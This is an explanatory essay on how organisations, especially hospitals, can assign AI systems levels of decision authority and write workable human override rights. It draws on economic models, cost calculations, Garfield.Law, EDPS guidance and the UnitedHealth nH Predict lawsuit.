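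The Utah draft would also make it hard to pass off A3 as A2. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample does not qualify, and neither does letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. A review also fails to qualify if the reviewer has too many outputs, too little time or too little information. The draft has no bill number yet and may change, but any hospital could already use these exclusions to test its approval steps.

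Developers are already publishing "skills", packaged instructions that an AI agent can follow, for delegated healthcare tasks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) sorted 557 published healthcare skills into five levels of autonomy. Delegated execution was the most common level, with 244 skills. Only 163 of the 557 carried a disclaimer or a statement of scope. The study counted published skills, which may differ a good deal from what hospitals use.

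### Why the level belongs to the step

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, because the same product can have different authority in different places. Suppose two hospitals buy the same head-scan software. In the first, radiologists read every scan within an hour, flagged or not, so a flag is advice at level A1. The second hospital reports unflagged night scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, so the software is clearing patients at level A3.

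For the invented hospital, a first list might look like this.

| Step | Level | Limit the hospital might set |
|---|---|---|
| Show the patient's earlier scans beside the new one | A0 | None |
| Mark a suspect region and suggest an urgent reading | A1 | The radiologist still views the whole scan |
| Draft the report | A2 | The radiologist approves each report after viewing the images |
| Move flagged scans up the queue | A3 | No unflagged scan waits more than four hours |
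| Advise stopping the patient's blood thinners | A1 | An emergency doctor decides and writes the order |

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating clinical AI, grants autonomy even more narrowly, for a specific combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. Permission to reorder the queue in the emergency department would not carry over to a children's ward, and a new version of the pathway would need its own permission.

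A hospital can also vary the AI's authority within a single step, depending on the type of case. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the AI act alone for a subset of patients and only support clinicians for the rest.

No list of authority levels will cover every action an AI might take. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objectives that designers give an AI with contracts, and argue that both are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee or describe every circumstance. The list therefore needs a default, and the safest is that the AI may not carry out any action the list leaves out.

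### Capability, permission and recovery

An organisation can give an AI system much less autonomy than it could technically handle. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil does this. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable and, if not, consider a lower level. If the risk remains unacceptable even with a person in full control, the company should redesign the system before using it.

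How much authority an AI should get depends largely on whether people can undo its actions. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI that commits changes to a software repository, where programmers can restore the earlier version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process. Even if the two have similar technical ability, the first could warrant far more freedom.

Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026) turns this into a fuller test for AI connected to physical equipment, such as a device that repositions patients. The AI must have demonstrated competence, but its authority also depends on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and contain the consequences. Liu and Liu present the test as a conceptual framework that still needs empirical validation.

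The test also applies to purely digital steps. A duty manager can see that the software has reordered the queue, switch the function off and restore the old order. This doesn't undo the delay for a patient with an undetected bleed who has already waited for hours, so the example sets a four-hour limit. Stopping blood thinners does worse on the test, because a doctor can restart the drug but a clot may have formed in the meantime.

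Low-risk steps need less protection. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on kidney care, would let an AI monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, within limits the hospital sets. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight helps most just before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and much less as a nominal review at the end. This is a reason for a hospital short of radiologists to move their time from routine approvals to the few steps that nobody can undo.

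The levels should also change with the evidence. *ClinGuard* includes a "circuit breaker" that lowers the AI's autonomy when measures such as differences between patient groups breach a threshold. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight, *w*, that an organisation can adjust continuously:

action taken = *w* × AI recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

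The reference comes from a method the organisation has validated independently. Suppose an insurer's AI suggests reserves of £8 million, its established model suggests £10 million, and the AI's weight, *w*, is 0.25. The insurer sets aside £9.5 million. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept revising the weight did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference did better when the AI was persistently poor. The method suits amounts of money better than head scans, because a decision on whether to operate cannot be averaged.

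### Formal and real authority

The A0 to A4 scale classifies formal authority. A recommendation that doctors always follow stays at A1, because a doctor still has to authorise the action. Liu and Liu describe a system's influence over the decision separately, so a hospital that records only the level could overlook who is deciding in practice.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how the two kinds of authority separate in a 1997 article, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a manager has the right to choose among several projects but has not studied them. Some are disastrous, so choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. A subordinate has studied the projects and recommends one. If the manager's and subordinate's interests are close enough, the manager does better to accept the recommendation than to reject it, so the subordinate has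 real authority without formal authority.

The manager can recover real authority by studying the projects too, but this takes effort. It also gives the subordinate less reason to study the projects, because they expect the manager to overrule them. Managers therefore face a tradeoff between control and their subordinates' initiative.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that an AI can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep final approval. A radiologist with no time to open a scan is in the same position as an uninformed manager. Even someone who chooses carefully among three treatments has not considered a fourth that the software left out.

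Some of this real authority belongs to the developer. Park gave language models 20 decisions with two options each and changed the context to see whether the recommendation would change. One open model became much less flexible after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. Organisations that use a commercial model can rewrite their instructions to it but cannot alter that training. Before relying on an approval step, they should test whether the AI's recommendation changes when the relevant facts do.

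Much of the argument about how best to divide decision authority rests on theory, because there is little direct evidence. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence on the question.

### Why the more accurate party may not be the one to put in charge

Letting an AI decide can be a mistake even when it is right more often than a professional. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed why in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which adapts a model by Aghion and Tirole. In their model, an organisation must give the final decision either to a professional or to an AI, knowing that the choice will affect how hard the professional works.

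One option is best for the organisation, one is best for the professional, and others are bad for both, but nobody knows at first which is which. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The model has these variables, with values invented for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Probability that the AI works out what the options are worth | 0.7 |
| *e* | Probability that the professional does, which rises with effort | Chosen by the professional |
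| *B* | Value to the organisation of its own favourite option | 1 |
| *α* | Share of *B* the organisation gets from the professional's favourite | 0.9 |
| *b* | Value to the professional of their own favourite | 0.6 |
| *β* | Share of *b* the professional gets from the organisation's favourite | 0.5 |

The organisation first allocates authority, and the professional then chooses how much effort to make. Whoever lacks authority reports what they have found, and the other party decides. The AI always recommends the organisation's favourite if it has worked out the values, and otherwise recommends nothing. The organisation can expect:

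- if the professional decides, *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
- if the AI decides, *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

In each line, the first term covers cases the party in charge has worked out, and the second covers cases where that party relies on the other party.

Professionals have more reason to make an effort when they are in charge than when the AI is. A professional in charge gains from effort even when the AI has an answer, because they can choose their own favourite instead. When the AI is in charge, their effort counts only if the AI has found nothing. The extra benefit from effort is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* when the professional is in charge and (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI is, and the second amount is smaller whenever *β* is below one. The paper describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

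Suppose effort reduces the professional's net benefit by *e*²/2, so the best choice of *e* equals the extra benefit. Without an AI, the professional would find the answer in 60 per cent of cases, fewer than the AI's 70 per cent. With the AI available, *e* is 0.39 if the professional decides and 0.18 if the AI decides.

Suppose an organisation handles 1,000 cases and scores one point whenever it gets its favourite option. With the professional in charge, the professional works out 390 cases, which earn 0.9 points each, or 351 in all. The AI supplies an answer in 70 per cent of the other 610, adding 427 points for a total of 778. With the AI in charge, the AI settles 700 cases and earns 700 points. The professional works out only 54 of the remaining 300, adding 49 points for a total of 749.

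The organisation therefore does better with the professional in charge, even though the AI is more accurate. The whole difference comes from the professional's lower effort when the AI has authority. If *e* stayed at 0.39, giving the AI authority would score 805, and the AI should decide. With these values of *α* and *β*, once *E* exceeds 0.875 the AI should have authority despite the lower effort.

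The result depends heavily on a conflict of interest. If the professional values the organisation's preferred option as highly as their own (*β* = 1), effort is the same under both arrangements and human authority has no advantage. A radiologist who wants only the correct diagnosis is close to this case. The model is more plausible where professionals' preferences differ from the organisation's, as with an auditor who would rather not upset a client. The model also omits other reasons for effort, such as professional pride and fear of discipline.

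The basic model also assumes that the AI either finds the right answer or recommends nothing, so the professional can tell when the AI needs help. Head-scan software breaks this assumption because it leaves both healthy scans and missed bleeds unflagged. A radiologist who checks unflagged scans less carefully will therefore check the missed bleeds less carefully too.

Athey and colleagues show that an organisation might prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could obtain, or one biased against the professional's preferences, to keep professionals putting in effort. A hospital could hardly defend installing software that misses more bleeds so that radiologists stay alert. It could instead use pay, job design and communication, which the paper deliberately sets aside. Susan Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people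 when AI does part of their jobs.

### What it costs to read the unflagged scans

The invented hospital's hardest choice is what to do with the 8,575 scans that the AI doesn't flag, 25 of which show bleeding. If nobody reads them, the AI is in effect issuing 8,575 normal reports at A3. If radiologists read them all, they will find some of the 25 but spend most of their time on healthy patients.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading a head scan without abnormalities takes an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds. At that speed, the 8,575 scans take about 1,200 hours. The table uses an assumed cost of £100 for an hour of a radiologist's time, which is about £14 a scan, and compares two rates at which radiologists might catch the missed bleeds.

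| Share of the 25 missed bleeds caught | Extra bleeds found | Scans read per extra bleed | Hours per extra bleed | Cost per extra bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 22.5 | 381 | 53 | £5,300 |
| 40 per cent | 10 | 858 | 120 | £12,000 |

The lower rate represents radiologists who look less carefully because the AI has flagged nothing. They spend the same 1,200 hours but find fewer than half as many bleeds.

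On cost alone, reading a scan is worthwhile if

cost of reading < chance of a missed bleed × chance of catching it × cost of a miss

The cost of a miss is an average, since some small bleeds heal without treatment and others disable or kill. Suppose one missed bleed in 50 causes harm that the hospital values at £500,000. The average is then £10,000. Reading an unflagged scan costs £14 and is worth £26 at the 90 per cent catch rate and £12 at the 40 per cent rate, so on these figures the hospital should read the scans only at the higher rate. If one missed bleed in ten caused that much harm, the average would be £50,000 and reading would be worth the cost at either rate.

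A hospital in the second position should try to raise the catch rate before it gives up on review. Raising it from 40 to 90 per cent would find 12.5 more bleeds in the same scans. At £10,000 each, the total of 22.5 bleeds found would be worth £225,000, and the reading would cost about £120,000. The hospital could therefore spend up to about £105,000 on keeping its radiologists attentive and still do better than by leaving the scans unread.

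The hospital could also have radiologists read only the riskier unflagged scans. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged scans belong to patients who take blood thinners or have recently injured their heads, and that these include 15 of the 25 missed bleeds. At a 90 per cent catch rate, radiologists would read 148 scans for each extra bleed they found in this group, at a cost of about £2,100. Among the remaining unflagged scans, they would read 731 for each extra bleed, at a cost of about £10,200. A hospital that put the cost of the average missed bleed at £10,000 would therefore read the first group and narrowly decide against reading the second. Any legal duty to have a doctor read every scan would override this calculation.

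Real figures suggest that the higher catch rate is attainable. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The best product left 3,704 scans unflagged, including 17 with bleeds. Of those 17, the first reader, usually a trainee, had found 10, or one for every 370 unflagged scans, and the second reader, a certified radiologist, had found 15, or one for every 247.

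The calculation depends heavily on the software. Another of the three products missed 64 bleeds among the 3,696 scans it did not flag. The first reader had found 43 of them, or one for every 86 unflagged scans. A hospital therefore needs figures for its own product on its own patients before it decides which scans to leave unread.

The Stockholm radiologists worked without AI, so their results cannot show what happens when people see that the software has flagged nothing. Other evidence on this is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a much smaller fall in the share of cancers detected, from 84 to 78 per cent with AI support.

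In a study by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, Moscow radiologists who could see the AI's results still found all 45 bleeds that it had missed. But nearly a third of the scans in that study showed bleeding, compared with one in 20 in the example, and people may search harder when they find something more often. Assuming a catch rate of 40 per cent is therefore pessimistic but not absurd.

False alarms also take time, but much less. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which a false flag on a head scan added a median of 1 minute 14 seconds to the reading. For the hospital's 950 false flags, that comes to about 20 hours.

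### Garfield.Law

A regulator can decide step by step how much authority an AI gets, as the SRA did with the English law firm Garfield.Law. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield as the first purely AI-based firm allowed to provide regulated legal services. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the authorisation process took eight months and covered the product, the people involved and the risks.

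The SRA says that the system will take a step only if the client has approved it. This corresponds to A2 on the clinical scale. The founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that the system drafts a letter and sends it back to the client to check.

| Step | What the AI may do | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Letter demanding payment | Draft it | The client approves it |
| Court claim | Prepare and issue it | The client approves it first |
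| Response to the defence, witness statements and trial documents | Prepare them | The client approves each step |
| Finding relevant case law | Nothing | Outside the system |
| Advice on the merits of the case | Nothing | The firm does not offer it |
| Arguing the case at trial | Nothing | A barrister, in the firm's first reported win |

The ban on proposing case law addresses a known weakness of language models, which sometimes invent or misstate precedents. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that Pinsent Masons, a large and experienced law firm, misled the High Court in 2026 after relying on AI search results, and then referred itself to the SRA. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that Garfield's website rules out advice on the merits.

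The client approves each step, usually without legal training. A client can tell whether an invoice is unpaid and whether a letter gets the dates right, but probably not whether a claim has omitted something the law requires. Keeping the AI away from case law removes a step where the client's approval would have been a very weak check. The arrangement relies on the firm's supervision and monitoring to catch the remaining legal errors, and the SRA wanted both to be closer during the launch. Named solicitors answer to the SRA for all the system's outputs.

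The small claims limit also keeps the consequences of an error fairly small. By July 2026, Garfield said clients had started more than 600 claims and it had recovered or resolved over £500,000, though neither figure measures how often its drafts contained mistakes. In its first reported win, a freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. The AI had prepared the case from the first letter to the trial documents, including four witness statements. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, and shortly before trial the firm instructed a barrister to argue the case.

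## Writing an override right that can be used

Like Garfield's clients, professionals may have the right to reject an AI's work but be unable to tell when they should. A policy may say that "the clinician may override the AI at any time" without giving the clinician the time or information to do so.

An organisation can reduce this risk by specifying eight things about the override right: who holds it, which outputs it covers, how long the holder has to use it, whether they may make a decision less cautious as well as more cautious, whether they must give reasons, what happens if nobody acts, who settles disagreements, and how the organisation protects someone who overrides.

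### Filling in the eight parts

The override right usually belongs to the person deciding the case, who knows it best and can act at once. But that person may have a reason not to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's assessments. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A separate overseer avoids this conflict but costs more and knows less about each case.

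Some powers belong with people other than the professional using the AI. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist can override a single output, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Requiring a supervisor's consent for each override is riskier, because the professional can't override the AI when the supervisor is absent, and the rule can create a responsibility gap.

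The right should cover what the software leaves out as well as what it displays. If the invented hospital lets radiologists override only "alerts", they can override the software on the 1,425 flagged scans but not on the 25 bleeds it missed. Some tasks may justify a narrower right. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a known minimum probability of including the correct one. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, confining people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. But it stops them from rejecting every answer, so it suits routine classification better than diagnosis.

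To set the time limit, the hospital should work out how long an override takes on a busy night. Suppose the software pages the emergency team ten minutes after a flag unless a radiologist cancels. A radiologist who has just started another scan may need eight and a half minutes to finish it and another eight and a half to read the flagged one, so the override right can expire before anyone can use it. A longer window would delay treatment for the one in three flagged patients who are bleeding. The hospital would do better to page the team immediately and let the radiologist stand the team down, since an unnecessary page is easy to reverse.

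The rule's writers should also consider carefully whether to allow overrides in one direction or both. Under a one-way right, a radiologist could order an urgent reading of any unflagged scan but could not cancel a flag. Mistakes would mostly waste time, but the hospital would have to treat all 950 false flags as emergencies. A two-way right would avoid this, but a tired radiologist might dismiss one of the 475 real bleeds. A compromise would let a radiologist add a flag on suspicion and remove one only after reading the whole scan. The rule should name the permitted actions, because "more caution" is ambiguous when both choices carry risks, as when deciding whether to stop blood thinners.

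Requiring a written reason for an override may make people more attentive, and it leaves a record to learn from. It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let an output stand because they doubt they could explain rejecting it. Radiologists in the invented hospital should reject 950 flags. At two minutes a form, that requires about 32 hours of paperwork, while agreeing requires none. Choosing a reason from a short list might take ten seconds, or under three hours in total. The hospital can remove the remaining imbalance by asking for a reason whichever way the radiologist decides.

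If nobody acts, the output can take effect, wait or go to somebody else. Letting it take effect keeps work moving and suits steps that staff can easily undo, such as reordering the queue. Holding it is safer for a report or a prescription, but a patient can be harmed while it waits unnoticed. Passing it on after a deadline solves that problem if somebody is on duty to receive it. Under any of these rules, the records should show whether somebody approved the output or nobody responded.

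The simplest rule for disagreements gives the last word to the person with decision authority. This is quick and keeps responsibility with one person, but a serious case may deserve a second opinion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, compares two ways of getting one in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its paper on human oversight of automated decisions. A second person can review the first one's decision, which suits work with time for deliberation. Or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answer, so that the first judgement does not influence the second. Two independent judgements may still differ, so the hospital also needs a tie-break, such as a third person's judgement.

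Finally, overriding is risky for the person who does it. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to be bleeding, there will be a record that a human contradicted a correct machine. A radiologist who accepts a false flag will probably face fewer questions. The EDPS says that people can exercise real control only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. Employers can promise not to discipline anyone for a good-faith override, and can keep override rates out of individual appraisals.

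Full immunity would go too far, since people can abuse the right to override. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who override outputs to feel needed, and imagine a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

### Four conditions and a check for each

A well-written override right can still be useless to the person who holds it. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (the necessary knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Their argument starts from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. People can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, they know about both the danger and the action, they can carry it out, and they want to.

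The table gives the four conditions with a check the invented hospital could run for each.

| Condition | What the person needs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A radiologist rejects a test case during a normal night shift, and the hospital times how long the rejection takes to reach the emergency team |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the available actions and their effects | Radiologists review past cases, including AI errors, with only the information they have on shift, and say which outputs they would override and how |
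| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through | The hospital adds test scans at unpredictable times and compares results from the start and end of shifts |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk while giving due weight to everyone affected | The hospital lists every target, bonus and penalty that applies to radiologists and asks whether a correct override could leave one worse off |

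The first check is meant to expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An option can be unattractive without being a pseudo-option. Someone who can stop a machine only by halting a whole production line has causal power, although they will hesitate to use it.

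Seeing the AI's answer first can be enough to impair a person's knowledge. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the information that fits it. Making people think about a case themselves before they decide seems to partly counter this effect, though they like the system less. The second check should therefore show radiologists the AI's output exactly as they see it at work, because a test without it would overstate how well they judge.

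Self-control covers attention as well as freedom of action. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy at work. The third check is based on a technique the EDPS describes in X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether they caught each one. A hospital would have to withdraw each test scan before anyone acted on it.

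In its version of the four conditions, the EDPS replaces self-control with agency, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. This puts more of the responsibility on the employer. An alert radiologist whose manager forbids overrides has self-control in the ordinary sense but no agency.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. If they are right, a radiologist who lacks one of these conditions is not morally responsible for failing to prevent a harm, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) is consistent with this argument. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This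 is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

The four conditions do not include a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" open because different settings need different levels of oversight. The hospital could set its own pass mark at the share of bleeds radiologists must find for reading unflagged scans to break even. That share is about 48 per cent if a missed bleed costs £10,000 on average and a reading costs £14. If radiologists find a smaller share of the bleeds in the test scans, the hospital should improve the conditions of review or stop relying on that review.

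### Twelve wrong assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers too optimistic, each with an example. The last column of the table gives a possible response to each for an organisation writing the override right.

| Assumption | Example from the EDPS | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 | State the conditions in which staff must switch it off |
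| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions | Define what triggers a handover and test it |
| Automation does not affect human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI was wrong | Have the person record a view first where time allows |
| A supervised decision is not an automated one | English police often followed a score for the risk of reoffending | Treat a case as automated unless somebody has reviewed it |
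| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change how the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm was applied | Name the holder and what they may change |
| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automatic controls | Test people and software together |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and guidance | Time a real override from start to finish |
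| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations | Show the system's limits beside its reasons |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM relied on busy oncologists to catch unsafe advice from Watson | Set a minimum accuracy for the software alone |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a violence risk tool | Write down when to override, and practise it |
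| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was watching television | Limit workload and long periods of passive monitoring |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices | Remove targets that penalise a correct override |

The EDPS chose these examples to illustrate what can go wrong, so they don't show how often oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Such cases don't establish whether overrides improve decisions on average.

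An employer can grant staff the right to override a system and then stop them from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In an office with a ban, advisers could no longer change the outcome, and an override button on the screen would not have given them a real option.

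In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared people's tax records with the income they had reported when claiming welfare, and often sent them debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor says staff had, in theory, the power and the understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed notices without proper review.

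People may respond to an employer's interests even without a formal target. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not those interests had been stated. So removing a bad target may not be enough, and managers may have to tell staff that they want correct overrides.

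### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known dispute over such a target concerns UnitedHealth, an American insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans. These plans may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where older patients receive daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Since July 2019 naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has reviewed these stays for the insurer. One naviHealth tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient's stay will last by comparing the patient with past patients.

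UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of who decides. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities, mostly on continuing stays. They may approve further days but may not deny them. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, and only they can deny coverage.

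The company presents nH Predict as a guide that helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and helps coordinators choose when to review whether the stay is still necessary. The coordinators set the final schedule using their clinical judgement. UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

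On paper this is a cautious arrangement. The coordinators have a one-way right in the patient's favour, and any denial needs a physician.

Reporting on naviHealth's internal documents suggests that the coordinators had less freedom in practice. Drawing on an investigation by the news outlet STAT, Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and no court has yet ruled on whether the target influenced decisions.

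A margin of 1 per cent on a projected stay of 20 days is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, one extra day would exceed it. If it applied to an average, a coordinator with 100 such patients could exceed the 2,000 projected days by 20. Four patients who each needed five more days would use up that allowance, and the coordinator could approve a fifth extension only if other patients left early.

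A target like this discourages the coordinator from approving days beyond the projection. If the coordinator instead refers the case to a medical director, the stay might still end by the projected date. The director might then deny coverage on Medicare's criteria without looking at nH Predict. The company's statement about its directors could therefore be accurate even if the tool strongly influenced which patients reached a director and when. This is an inference from the reported target and the company's description of the roles, and the records needed to test it are part of the lawsuit.

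The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals to deny coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but denies every allegation it does not expressly admit.

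The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate also comes from the complaint. As Potter explains, the complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 100,000 patients refused coverage, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were mistakes, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

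In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, which depend on whether the company kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The people affected by a decision may therefore be able to enforce a promise about who makes it.

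On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a broad set of records, including documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, the company's AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and any savings the company expected from buying naviHealth (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The court refused access to the source code and the data behind the tool. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* treats the order as a sign that courts may make insurers disclose how such tools work.

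The most important records for the override right concern performance evaluations, pay and discipline. UnitedHealth had produced evaluation criteria for the medical directors who handled skilled nursing claims. The court ordered it to do the same for care coordinators and to include records back to November 2017, before it began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs could see whether incentives changed. The company initially had less than two months to comply, with a deadline of 29 April (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

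The order does not resolve the dispute, and expressly leaves for later whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions. It cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth started using both in July 2019, so we cannot tell from the increase alone how much was due to the software and how much to a stricter reviewer.

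The case is still far from trial. In August 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argued that members had overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the claims review they were promised. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts. Under the earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to seek class-action certification, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, though the September ruling may lead to later dates.

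### How to set targets without removing the right

An employer should not judge people by how closely their decisions match the AI they oversee, whatever the courts decide about UnitedHealth. Such a target penalises correct and incorrect overrides equally. It also makes evidence about the software unreliable. If staff shorten stays to match a projection, the projection will look accurate even if patients went home too soon.

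An insurer can still control its costs. It could give the team that maintains the model an accuracy target, measured on stays whose length the prediction did not influence. It could judge coordinators on whether they reviewed cases on time and documented the patient's needs, and track how many discharged patients return to hospital. A target for returns to hospital rewards approving unnecessary days, so the insurer would also need to read a sample of cases.

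Speed targets need the same scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a target gives a radiologist four minutes per scan and a proper reading takes more than eight, it has the same effect as a target for agreeing with the AI.

### A model clause

The invented hospital could write the right for its head-scan software as follows.

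> 1. The radiologist on duty may reject or change any output, including the absence of a flag and a scan's place in the queue. The duty manager may switch off automatic reordering.
> 2. A radiologist may add a flag on suspicion, but may remove one only after reading the whole scan.
> 3. The software may page the emergency team immediately. The team will not start treatment based on a flag alone.
> 4. If nobody has read an unflagged scan within four hours, it goes to the on-call radiologist. A lack of objection does not authorise the software to issue a report.
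> 5. The radiologist will choose a reason from a short list when accepting or removing a flag.
> 6. An override takes effect at once. If another doctor disputes it, a second radiologist will read the scan without seeing the first report. The patient will have urgent status until the two radiologists agree or the senior radiologist decides.
> 7. The hospital will give radiologists enough time to read each scan properly. It will not set targets for agreement with the software or penalise anyone for an override made in good faith.
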